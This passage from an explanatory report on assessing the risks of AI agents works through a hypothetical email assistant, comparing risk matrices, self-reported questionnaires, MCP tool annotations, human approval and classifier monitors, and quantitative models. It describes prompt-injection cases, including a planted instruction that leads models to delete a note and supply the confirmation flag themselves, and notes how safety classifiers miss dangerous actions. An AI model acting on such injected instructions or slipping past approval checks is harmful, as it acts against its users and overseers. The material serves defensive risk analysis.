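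This result depends on how the hazards are distributed. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence are positively correlated, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. The mail assistant probably shows some negative correlation, since it often writes clumsy replies but rarely leaks whole contracts.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked real data for reversals, in which a hazard gets a higher rating than another that carries more risk. They rated 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Hazards rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000, which confirms the matrix's poor resolution. But every hazard rated medium carried more risk than those rated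 low. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium despite carrying less risk than a real virus rated low.

A strong negative correlation therefore makes reversals possible but not certain. The data contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced the worst ones, so this was a limited test. Vatanpour and colleagues advise organisations to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

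### Replies from people who use matrices

Talbot complains that Cox's paper uses a poor example of a consequence table and doesn't properly describe likelihood. Clear definitions reduce arguments about which cell a hazard belongs in, but the geometrical point holds however well the levels are defined.

A better reply is to change the scales. Vatanpour and colleagues report Levine's proposal to make each level a fixed multiple of the one below. If each level is ten times the last on both scales, the two ratings can be added, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Hazards whose totals differ by one can still end up in the wrong order, but the error is always less than tenfold. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is always right. That is accurate enough for a quick assessment.

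Talbot suggests a similar fix, writing the expected loss in each cell and assigning ratings from those amounts. In his example, all medium risks have expected losses between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion. This makes the ratings comparable, but the organisation then has to define its levels in terms of money and probability, which is much of the work a matrix was supposed to avoid.

In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman drew on his experience of a crewed spaceflight programme to reject the multiplication altogether. His programme defines five levels on each axis in engineering terms for every class of risk, and a board reviews the evidence on each active risk. Most AI teams could not use a matrix nearly this carefully to assess a new email tool.

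### A cut-off that drops the larger risk

Suppose the mail assistant has two hazards. Hazard X is the leak of a major contract, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 million. The developer scores it 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Hazard Y is an unauthorised promise to a customer, which has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $100,000. The developer scores it 3 on both scales.

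The expected loss from X is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. For Y it is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000 a year. X has ten times the expected loss, and a single occurrence of it is also worse. Yet a rule that keeps only hazards scoring at least 3 on both scales keeps Y and drops X.

Published versions of the ARC procedure set the cut-off differently. Khoo and colleagues set separate minimums for impact and likelihood. GovTech Singapore's guide for developers sets the threshold at "3*3" and keeps only hazards that score higher, which probably means that impact multiplied by likelihood must exceed 9. The guide for governance teams offers three more rules for organisations willing to accept different levels of risk.

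| Rule | Hazard X (impact 5, likelihood 2) | Hazard Y (3 on both) |
|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues, Researcher example: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Khoo and colleagues, Vibe Coder example, and GovTech Singapore's "moderate" rule: at least 3 on both | Dropped | Kept |
| Product of at least 9 | Kept | Kept |
| GovTech Singapore's developer guide: product above 9 | Kept | Dropped |
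| GovTech Singapore's "conservative" rule: at least 3 on both, or impact of at least 4 | Kept | Kept |
| GovTech Singapore's "aggressive" rule: impact of at least 4 and likelihood of at least 3, or impact of 5 | Kept | Dropped |

The "aggressive" rule, meant for start-ups and internal tools, catches the contract leak, but the "moderate" rule for more cautious companies has no exception for severe harm and so misses it.

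The product rule gives a better answer here, but only by luck. X scores 10 and Y scores 9, which makes them look almost equal. A loss of exactly $100,000 lies on the boundary between two of GovTech Singapore's impact levels, and if the developer rates Y's impact as 4, its product rises to 12 and overtakes X's. The "at least 3 on both" rule uses only the order of the levels, so it avoids improper arithmetic, but it still drops the larger risk. Adding the ratings would work best in this example because each level is worth ten times the one below. The totals would be 7 and 6, correctly indicating a tenfold difference.

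ARC's detailed examples, Researcher and the fact-checking system, don't show the problem because neither contains a rare but severe hazard like X. In both, every hazard rated 4 or 5 for impact is also rated 4 or 5 for likelihood. An exception for severe impact would have added nothing to either team's list, which suggests that it needn't create much extra work. An organisation that uses separate minimums should add this exception.

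### How far raters agree

These comparisons depend on different assessors giving the same ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which warns of "significant variation between raters". The Cloud Security Alliance publishes no figures on how often two assessors of the same system agree.

Zhao and colleagues' reviewers sometimes disagreed about which abilities a tool had. Choosing among five levels of likelihood requires finer judgement, so reviewers could well agree less often. Scores can also be inconsistent within a single document. In the Researcher example, Khoo and colleagues give the same hazard, an inability to audit failures, an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in another.

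Vague wording is one cause of disagreement. Krisper cites a car safety standard in which one level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Something that happens eight times a year could belong to either. Manufacturers have a reason to prefer the lower rating, because reducing the required safety class by one step can halve the development work. Krisper adds that people avoid the ends of a scale and judge the same question differently from one day to the next.

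Multiplying ratings magnifies small disagreements between assessors. If one engineer rates a failure 5 on all three FMEA scales and another rates it 6, their scores are 125 and 216. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, an assessor who rates every factor 2 gets 16, and one who rates every factor 3 gets 81. Applying a cut-off to each rating separately avoids this magnification, but a one-point difference can still change the outcome. For example, Hazard Y drops off the list if its likelihood is rated 2 instead of 3.

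Descriptions that people can check, such as sums of money or events per year, should reduce the disagreement. Before setting a cut-off, an organisation can also measure the disagreement with little effort by asking two people to rate the same few systems separately and comparing their ratings.

### When a coarse score is good enough

A coarse score works well for deciding what to examine first. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a matrix quickly shows which issues are most significant, and engineers can use one to judge the significance of a proposed design change. A score is also a useful starting point for discussion. Risktec's *The Matrix Reloaded* recommends matrices for this, but warns that people may use them to avoid thinking hard or to justify a decision they have already made.

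A simple way to test whether a score is good enough is to move each rating up and down by one level and see whether the decision changes. An occasional spelling mistake in a message to a colleague will stay below any sensible cut-off, so nobody needs a better estimate. Hazard X fails the test under the "moderate" rule, because a likelihood of 3 would put it back on the list. For a hazard like this, the organisation should estimate the actual probability and loss, or apply the controls if they are cheap.

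The test works on one hazard at a time, and scores can't be added across hazards. According to the international standard, no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. Suppose a developer divides the contract leak into five entries, for attachments, quoted text, forwarded threads, wrong recipients and injected instructions. If each has an independent 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. A cut-off on likelihood could drop all five entries, even though it might have kept a single entry for the whole hazard. Assessors should therefore group entries that lead to the same harm before rating them.

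## Who answers the questions and who approves the action

Trigger rules, checklists, combination rules and scores all depend on somebody's answers, and the approval process usually doesn't catch a wrong one. Most answers come from the system's developers or the makers of its tools. Many forms also rely on a person to approve individual actions once the system is running.

### Developers who describe their own product

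Developers usually fill in the form because they know their system best, but they may not know how risky it is. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. All had built agents for users and tried to reduce the risks. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product. During the hour-long interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks and explained the order. They also drew a diagram of one risk their team had tackled, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

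Ten of the 35 developers described trouble assessing risks at all. They lacked reliable examples of correct and incorrect behaviour to test against, and they doubted that general benchmarks would predict what an agent does in live use. One developer, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect." Nine described agents as too new for their organisation to have established practices or experienced staff to ask. If a form requires a likelihood from 1 to 5, these developers will still enter a number, and an approver can't tell it from one based on evidence.

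The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product's success. They gave priority to anything that would make the agent do its task badly, put users off, fail in production or break a regulation. Many worried about leaks of company or customer data, but they paid less attention to broader harms such as lost jobs and the privacy of end users. The mail assistant's developers would probably think of clumsy replies early, because their colleagues would complain, but they might think much later, if at all, about the outsiders whose messages the assistant reads.

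Fifteen developers also described taking only limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One said that if the agent's results still couldn't be reproduced after the developer's best efforts, this was "basically the organization's responsibility". If one team builds the mail assistant and another builds the send tool, each may leave the questions about recipients to the other.

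These figures count the people at a single company who raised each subject in conversation, so they don't show how common each problem is among developers generally. The sample probably makes developers look better prepared than they are, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents.

### The incentive to pass

The interviews show why developers might adjust their answers to get a product approved, though they didn't test whether developers do so. Twenty-two of the 35 interviewees said that reducing risk added engineering work, ten said it competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. A developer who reports a hazard may therefore have to build another control and launch later, while leaving it out usually has no immediate consequence.

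The mail assistant's developer can make approval more likely without lying. They could write that the assistant sends only to "known contacts", when the software counts anyone who has ever written to the employee as known. They could also tick "human oversight" because the employee can look through the sent messages afterwards. Both answers are defensible. Krisper pointed out that car manufacturers have a similar incentive to choose the lower of two plausible safety ratings.

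Developers don't always follow the incentive, however. Some of the IBM developers gave a risk higher priority when they didn't know how to reduce it. One ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because an agent could leak the data in many unpredictable ways and there was no well-understood remedy.

An organisation can make it harder to give overly favourable answers by asking for facts rather than judgements, for example "Which addresses can this tool write to?" instead of "Is external communication adequately controlled?" Software can also copy the list of tools and permissions directly from the system's settings. Some answers, such as how sensitive a mailbox is, will still need judgement, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should check those.

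### Automated product review at Meta

Meta has based a much larger review process on developers' answers. For years, human reviewers had to approve new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before a team could release them. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported in May that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Their report for the US broadcaster NPR drew on internal documents.

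Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision". The decision identifies areas of risk and the requirements that the team must verify it has met before launch. People still review some projects manually, for example when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. According to the documents, manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request one.

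The product team's new role may matter more than the use of AI to make decisions, which drew much of the criticism. The team supplies the answers, helps decide whether a human reviewer gets involved, and confirms that the controls are in place. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", although he saw room for automation if the company didn't push it too far.

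Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed the company considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account more strongly. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that people write down decisions in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and that a system applies them and refers the issues it flags, including areas the automation doesn't cover, to a person.

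Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts mostly agree on how the process works. He described a rule-based assessment at Meta in which software looks up the requirements. This keeps busy reviewers from forgetting a requirement and gives them more time for unusual cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort if people checked the system.

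Software can refer an unusual project to a person only if the answers show that it is unusual. Suppose a team describes a new tool for sending messages as "improved message handling". The system may return the standard requirements for message handling, and an auditor who rereads the questionnaire will find that the decision follows from the answers. To find the mistake, the auditor has to examine the product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, raised a related objection in September 2025 in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, which argues that assessors need to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as its technical structure.

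Meta continued in the same direction on 23 October 2025, when it told staff in its risk organisation that it was eliminating roles because technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of roles cut at more than 100.

By March 2026, AI was part of the core of Meta's risk review programme, according to Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product (*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, 2026). He describes a system that finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents in advance and looks for problems during development. He says it helps teams address concerns faster and more accurately, but this is the company's assessment of its own system.

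Filling in forms automatically could weaken the incentive to leave things out. A program that works from a product's code might list an outgoing channel that a developer would have forgotten or preferred not to mention. But developers who receive a completed form may approve it without reading it closely, especially if the first twenty forms were correct.

### Labels from the makers of tools

When a tool comes from an outside server, the developer may know little about it beyond what the server declares. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four optional labels, called annotations, to each tool:

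- *readOnlyHint*: whether the tool only reads and changes nothing;
- *destructiveHint*: whether it may delete or overwrite something;
- *idempotentHint*: whether repeating the same call has no further effect;
- *openWorldHint*: whether it reaches systems outside a closed set.

An application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user, much as Meta suggested for its Rule of Two, but none of the four labels covers access to private data. A tool that searches the employee's mailbox can be correctly labeled read-only even though it can expose years of contracts. The labels are also open to interpretation. The maker of a tool that sends messages might reasonably mark it as non-destructive because sending deletes nothing.

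Many tools have no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the protocol's official registry in August 2026. He drew 400 at random from those that users install locally through npm, a distribution service for software packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

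In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, of which 16 worked, the share was 41.5%, so studying only well-known servers would give too favourable a picture. The random draw was also limited, because it excluded remote servers, the larger and faster-growing part of the registry, and because half of the servers drawn never ran.

Among the working servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. A missing label therefore reflects the server author's habits more than the tool itself. An assessor shouldn't take it to mean that the tool is harmless, or that the author considered the question and had nothing to declare. Afsar checked only whether labels were present, not whether they were correct.

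### Servers and applications that leave the question to each other

As a precaution, the protocol counts an unlabelled tool as destructive. Applications must also distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether anyone asks the user before a destructive tool runs. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so the mail assistant's send tool would qualify.

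The host, which is the application the user works in, can show a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can also send a question for the host to show the user, through a feature called elicitation. But some hosts don't support elicitation, and the protocol doesn't specify whether the server should then go ahead or refuse.

Yao and colleagues read source code on both the server and host sides. From a sample of 1,000 server repositories, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). Most of the rest have one that the model can complete itself by adding something like "confirm=true" to its request. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits for building agents, 32 have no approval step by default. These are 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 development kits.

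Some developers explicitly rely on another part of the system to handle approval. According to its documentation, one mapping server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Development kits leave approval to the application developer, and 12 of the 16 provide a way to add it. A developer who doesn't know this may assume that the kit or the server already requires approval.

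The researchers then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run by default without enforced human approval. They also calculated what would happen if either the tools or the applications changed their behaviour. The last column of the table covers tools that the researchers' software flagged as destructive but that turned out on closer reading not to be.

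| Behaviour | Destructive tool runs without enforced approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User is asked about a tool that isn't destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person confirms | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

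Relaying questions achieves little because so few servers send any. Changing the applications' defaults works much better, and the remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools mislabeled as read-only or non-destructive. It also greatly increases the number of unnecessary prompts.

The percentages describe pairs of programs under default settings, so they don't measure how often users aren't asked to confirm an action. Popular products can also differ from the open-source sample. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered the figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. Language models did most of the labelling, but two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

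A confirmation offers little protection if the model can supply it. Yao and colleagues built a test server with a tool for deleting notes and planted an instruction to delete a note that the user hadn't mentioned. In one version, the tool required "confirm=true", but the planted text didn't say so. Across five low-cost models, 127 of 169 attempts to delete the extra note still succeeded, because the model set the flag itself. An assessor who sees "requires confirmation" in a tool's documentation should therefore check whether a person or the model confirms the action.

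For the mail assistant, the organisation should turn on approval in its own application, whatever safeguards the server is said to have. It can test this in a few minutes by asking the assistant to send a harmless message and checking whether an approval prompt appears before the message is sent.

### People who approve actions

Yao and colleagues recorded whether an approval step exists, but not whether anyone reads the prompt. The largest test of whether people read it comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier (here a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews each action instead of the user. Anthropic published its results in August 2026 to justify making auto mode the default, so it had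 a clear interest in human approval doing badly. The company also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

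Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The stakes don't easily explain this drop, because they stayed the same throughout the session. The drop is an example of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a question they have answered too many times.

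Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. They may want a different design, but they seem to engage more with a question that comes up less often and covers more.

Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A form that records "human approval: yes" can therefore become inaccurate within a week of launch. An organisation that relies on approval as a control should stop users from disabling it, or at least record when they do.

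### Replacing the approver with a classifier

Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be subtler.

Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test on 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. The classifier let 17% of them through, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The 17% comes from a very small sample, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the figure is a useful correction to the 89%.

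The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up some code, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. A classifier for the mail assistant could make the same mistake if an employee wrote "sort out the supplier's questions" and the assistant attached a confidential price list.

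Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

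Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers, 17 of whom worried about controls that behave inconsistently. Many of these controls depend on language models themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But few people seem to check carefully when they have to do it all day.

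The mail assistant could therefore use a classifier for most messages and leave the employee the few decisions that deserve attention. Each prompt should show the recipient's full address and any attachments first, because a polite, well-written draft can distract from both. This matters especially if the organisation relies on the Rule of Two's exception allowing all three properties under human approval.

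The organisation can also test whether approvers read the drafts they approve. Once or twice a month, the software could show an employee a draft addressed to the wrong company with a contract attached, and block it from being sent even if the employee approves it. Employees should know that these tests happen, but not when. If most employees approve the test drafts, the assessment should stop counting their approval as a control, and the organisation should review the ratings that relied on it.

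## Quantitative risk assessment of the same change

Two defensible sets of ratings gave the mail assistant scores of 12 and 54, but neither score shows how many harmful messages to expect. A quantitative assessment estimates that number. The estimate may be badly wrong, but an organisation can compare it with the cost of a control and, eventually, with the number that occurred.

### Scenarios and event trees

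Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the best-established method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme, after which industries such as nuclear power and chemical manufacturing adopted it. For a nuclear plant, for example, analysts identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each, so engineers know where extra protection would help most.

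An analyst starts by writing scenarios, each of which is a chain of events that ends in harm. An event tree sets out the chain and branches at every step that could go either way. The analyst estimates how often the first event occurs, then the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives the frequency of the harm, and multiplying the frequency by the average loss gives the expected loss per year. (A fault tree works backwards, from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it.)

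Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. In the mail assistant's tree, for instance, the last probability is the chance that an employee refuses a draft written under an attacker's influence. Employees may refuse these drafts less often than other bad drafts, because an attacker can make the message look routine.

Suppose 40 employees use the assistant and each receives ten outside messages per working day, or about 100,000 a year altogether. The assistant now has its send tool, and the employee approves each message before it goes out. The first three inputs below are invented. The last is based on the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which involved computer commands rather than emails.

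| Step | Input | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives from outside | 100,000 a year | 100,000 |
| It contains hostile instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| The assistant follows them and drafts a harmful message | 1% | 0.1 |
| The employee approves the draft | 86.4% | 0.086 |

The result is about 0.09 harmful sends a year, or about one every 11 to 12 years. If harmful sends occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 8%.

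Suppose nine out of ten harmful sends cost $10,000 each and the tenth, which contains a major contract, costs $1 million. The average loss per harmful send is then $109,000, and the expected loss is about $9,400 a year. More than 90% of that comes from the $1 million send, which is expected less than once a century, so the organisation will probably see no loss for years and then one much larger than the annual average.

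### Which inputs matter most

Because the tree multiplies its inputs, doubling any of the first three doubles the result. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Harmful sends a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside messages | 80,000 to 125,000 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Hostile share | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 to 0.86 |
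| Success rate of hostile messages | 0.09% to 19.03% | 0.008 to 1.6 |
| Drafts the employee refuses | 17% to 5% | 0.083 to 0.095 |

The success rate matters most. Its two values come from a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If these rates carried over to email, the choice of model could change the result by a factor of about 200.

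The share of messages that are hostile is nearly as important and harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to check about 30,000 messages and find no attacks, while being able to recognise every attack. The number of messages, by contrast, is available from the mail server.

Uncertainty about the refusal rate has little effect on the result, because most harmful drafts get through anywhere in the range that testers found. Blocking more of them could still be worthwhile. If a classifier stopped 89% of harmful drafts, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, the result would fall to about 0.01.

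Analysts often combine the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the hostile share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that the success rate is between 0.1% and 10%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, the 90% range for the result is about 0.003 to 2.3 harmful sends a year.

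The average of that distribution is about 0.6, seven times the central estimate, because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones. An organisation budgeting for losses should use the average, which raises the expected loss from $9,400 to about $67,000 a year. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate a risk considerably, even when each guess is reasonable.

### What 720 failed attacks can show

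Test data can narrow the range for the attack success rate. In the evaluation Anthropic commissioned, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters malicious instructions, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

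The true success rate can be above zero even if all 720 attempts fail. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%, which is therefore the upper 95% bound on the success rate.

However, ten runs of the same scenario may not be independent. If a model reacts to a scenario the same way every time, nine of the ten runs add no information and the test amounts to 72 attempts, for which the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.1%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between this and the bound for independent runs. A test without any successes can't show where, because it has no variation between scenarios to compare with the variation between runs. Testing three models doesn't help, since they all faced the same scenarios.

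For the mail assistant, a success rate of 0.42% would mean about 0.04 harmful sends a year, or about one every 28 years. A rate of 4.1% would mean about 0.35 a year, or about one every three years. Both estimates come from the same test result.

Both bounds also assume that real attacks resemble those in the test. The evaluation used coding agents with a browser, not a mail assistant. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the results faced attacks designed for a different model. A real attacker can try messages on the product itself until one works.

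This happened within weeks, when security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack designed for Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August 2026. Willison (2026) reported his claim that it works 80% of the time. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the underlying counts. The main version succeeded in three of five runs, and a variant succeeded in three of five in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Even so, three successes in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95%, which is far above either bound from the evaluation.

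The two results are consistent because the evaluation estimates how often attacks from a fixed collection succeed, while Rehberger's runs estimate how often one attack succeeds after an expert has adapted it to the target. The mail assistant's tree needs a mixture of the two rates. If one of the ten yearly hostile messages used an attack that works 60% of the time, it would add about 0.5 harmful sends a year, several times the original total.

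An organisation that runs its own tests should test more scenarios rather than repeat the same ones. About 300 independent scenarios without a successful attack would support an attack success rate below 1%, and about 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. The organisation should also let some testers adapt their attacks to the assistant, and record how many attempts they needed.

### Likelihood bands for AI systems

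For many AI hazards there is nothing comparable to test. Wisakanto and colleagues, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted PRA to this situation by asking assessors for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Their main concern is harm to society from advanced general-purpose systems. A spreadsheet workbook takes the assessors through the following steps:

1. *Set the depth.* The assessors choose a protocol, which can range from a quick pass over broad features to a detailed study of how features interact. They also record the system's design, intended use and safeguards.
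2. *Choose a feature.* The framework has four groups: capabilities (mostly model skill), domain knowledge, affordances such as internet access, and the areas of life where harm could occur.
3. *Write scenarios.* The assessors imagine the chosen feature at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and consider what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from a system that does something well as well as harm from its mistakes, and write out the chain of events.
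4. *Rate the severity.* There are six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and other effects.
5. *Rate the likelihood.* There are nine levels, from odds of 1:1–1:10 down to odds beyond 1 in a trillion. For a complicated scenario, the assessors estimate each step separately. They might multiply the probability that a dangerous skill exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse.
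6. *Combine the ratings.* A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest risk level for each group of features.

The assessors record their evidence and assumptions throughout. In a team, each member first makes an independent estimate. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasoning, and the final assessment uses the highest estimate that remains after this discussion. Results from other kinds of tests can also serve as evidence. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, assessors can use that figure for the relevant step after adjusting it for differences between the test and the scenario.

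In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the mail assistant, an attacker plants a document in the material that an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document, follows its hidden instructions, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The mail assistant's yearly probability of 8% would fall just below the workbook's top likelihood band, and a third more mail would move it into that band. A leaked contract would probably rank near the bottom of a severity scale that extends to global catastrophe, so a company would need to write its own scale for ordinary losses.

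The final table is a risk matrix, so this adaptation is only partly quantitative. Its likelihood levels have numerical meanings, which avoids some of the faults of ordinal scores. But the report card takes the highest level rather than a sum, so ten scenarios at the same level look the same as one, though a separate output counts the scenarios in each cell. Keeping the highest estimate is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing a catastrophe, but it would exaggerate the expected loss if a team used it to decide whether a control is worth its cost.

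### A risk model built from expert estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI increases the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the full method. Murray and several of the others work at the research organisation SaferAI.

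Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The mail assistant's tree has the same form, with the first two factors combined into the number of hostile messages.

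Murray and colleagues first used incident reports, case studies and expert reviews to estimate each factor for attackers without significant help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to complete particular tasks from two public benchmarks of hacking skill. This links benchmark results to real-world losses, though the benchmarks don't cover some relevant skills, such as deceiving people.

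Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 people approached, supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each combination of factor and benchmark task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. In a form of Delphi study, they made their estimates separately, discussed their reasoning in a workshop, and then revised their numbers. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results, drawing all its inputs from one expert at a time to keep each person's estimates together.

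For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five different experts. AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, so AI appeared to help with both the number of attacks and their quality. The estimated damage rose further for AI skilled enough to complete all the benchmark tasks.

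On the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by human experts and by experts simulated with a language model differed by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The number of hostile messages in the mail assistant example is a quantity of this kind.

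In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, the method probably explains more of the result than AI does. The language model's output suggested that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its average, even if the best guess stays the same. One human expert also gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account.

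Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope instead that published estimates will let experts see precisely where they disagree.

### How the two approaches compare
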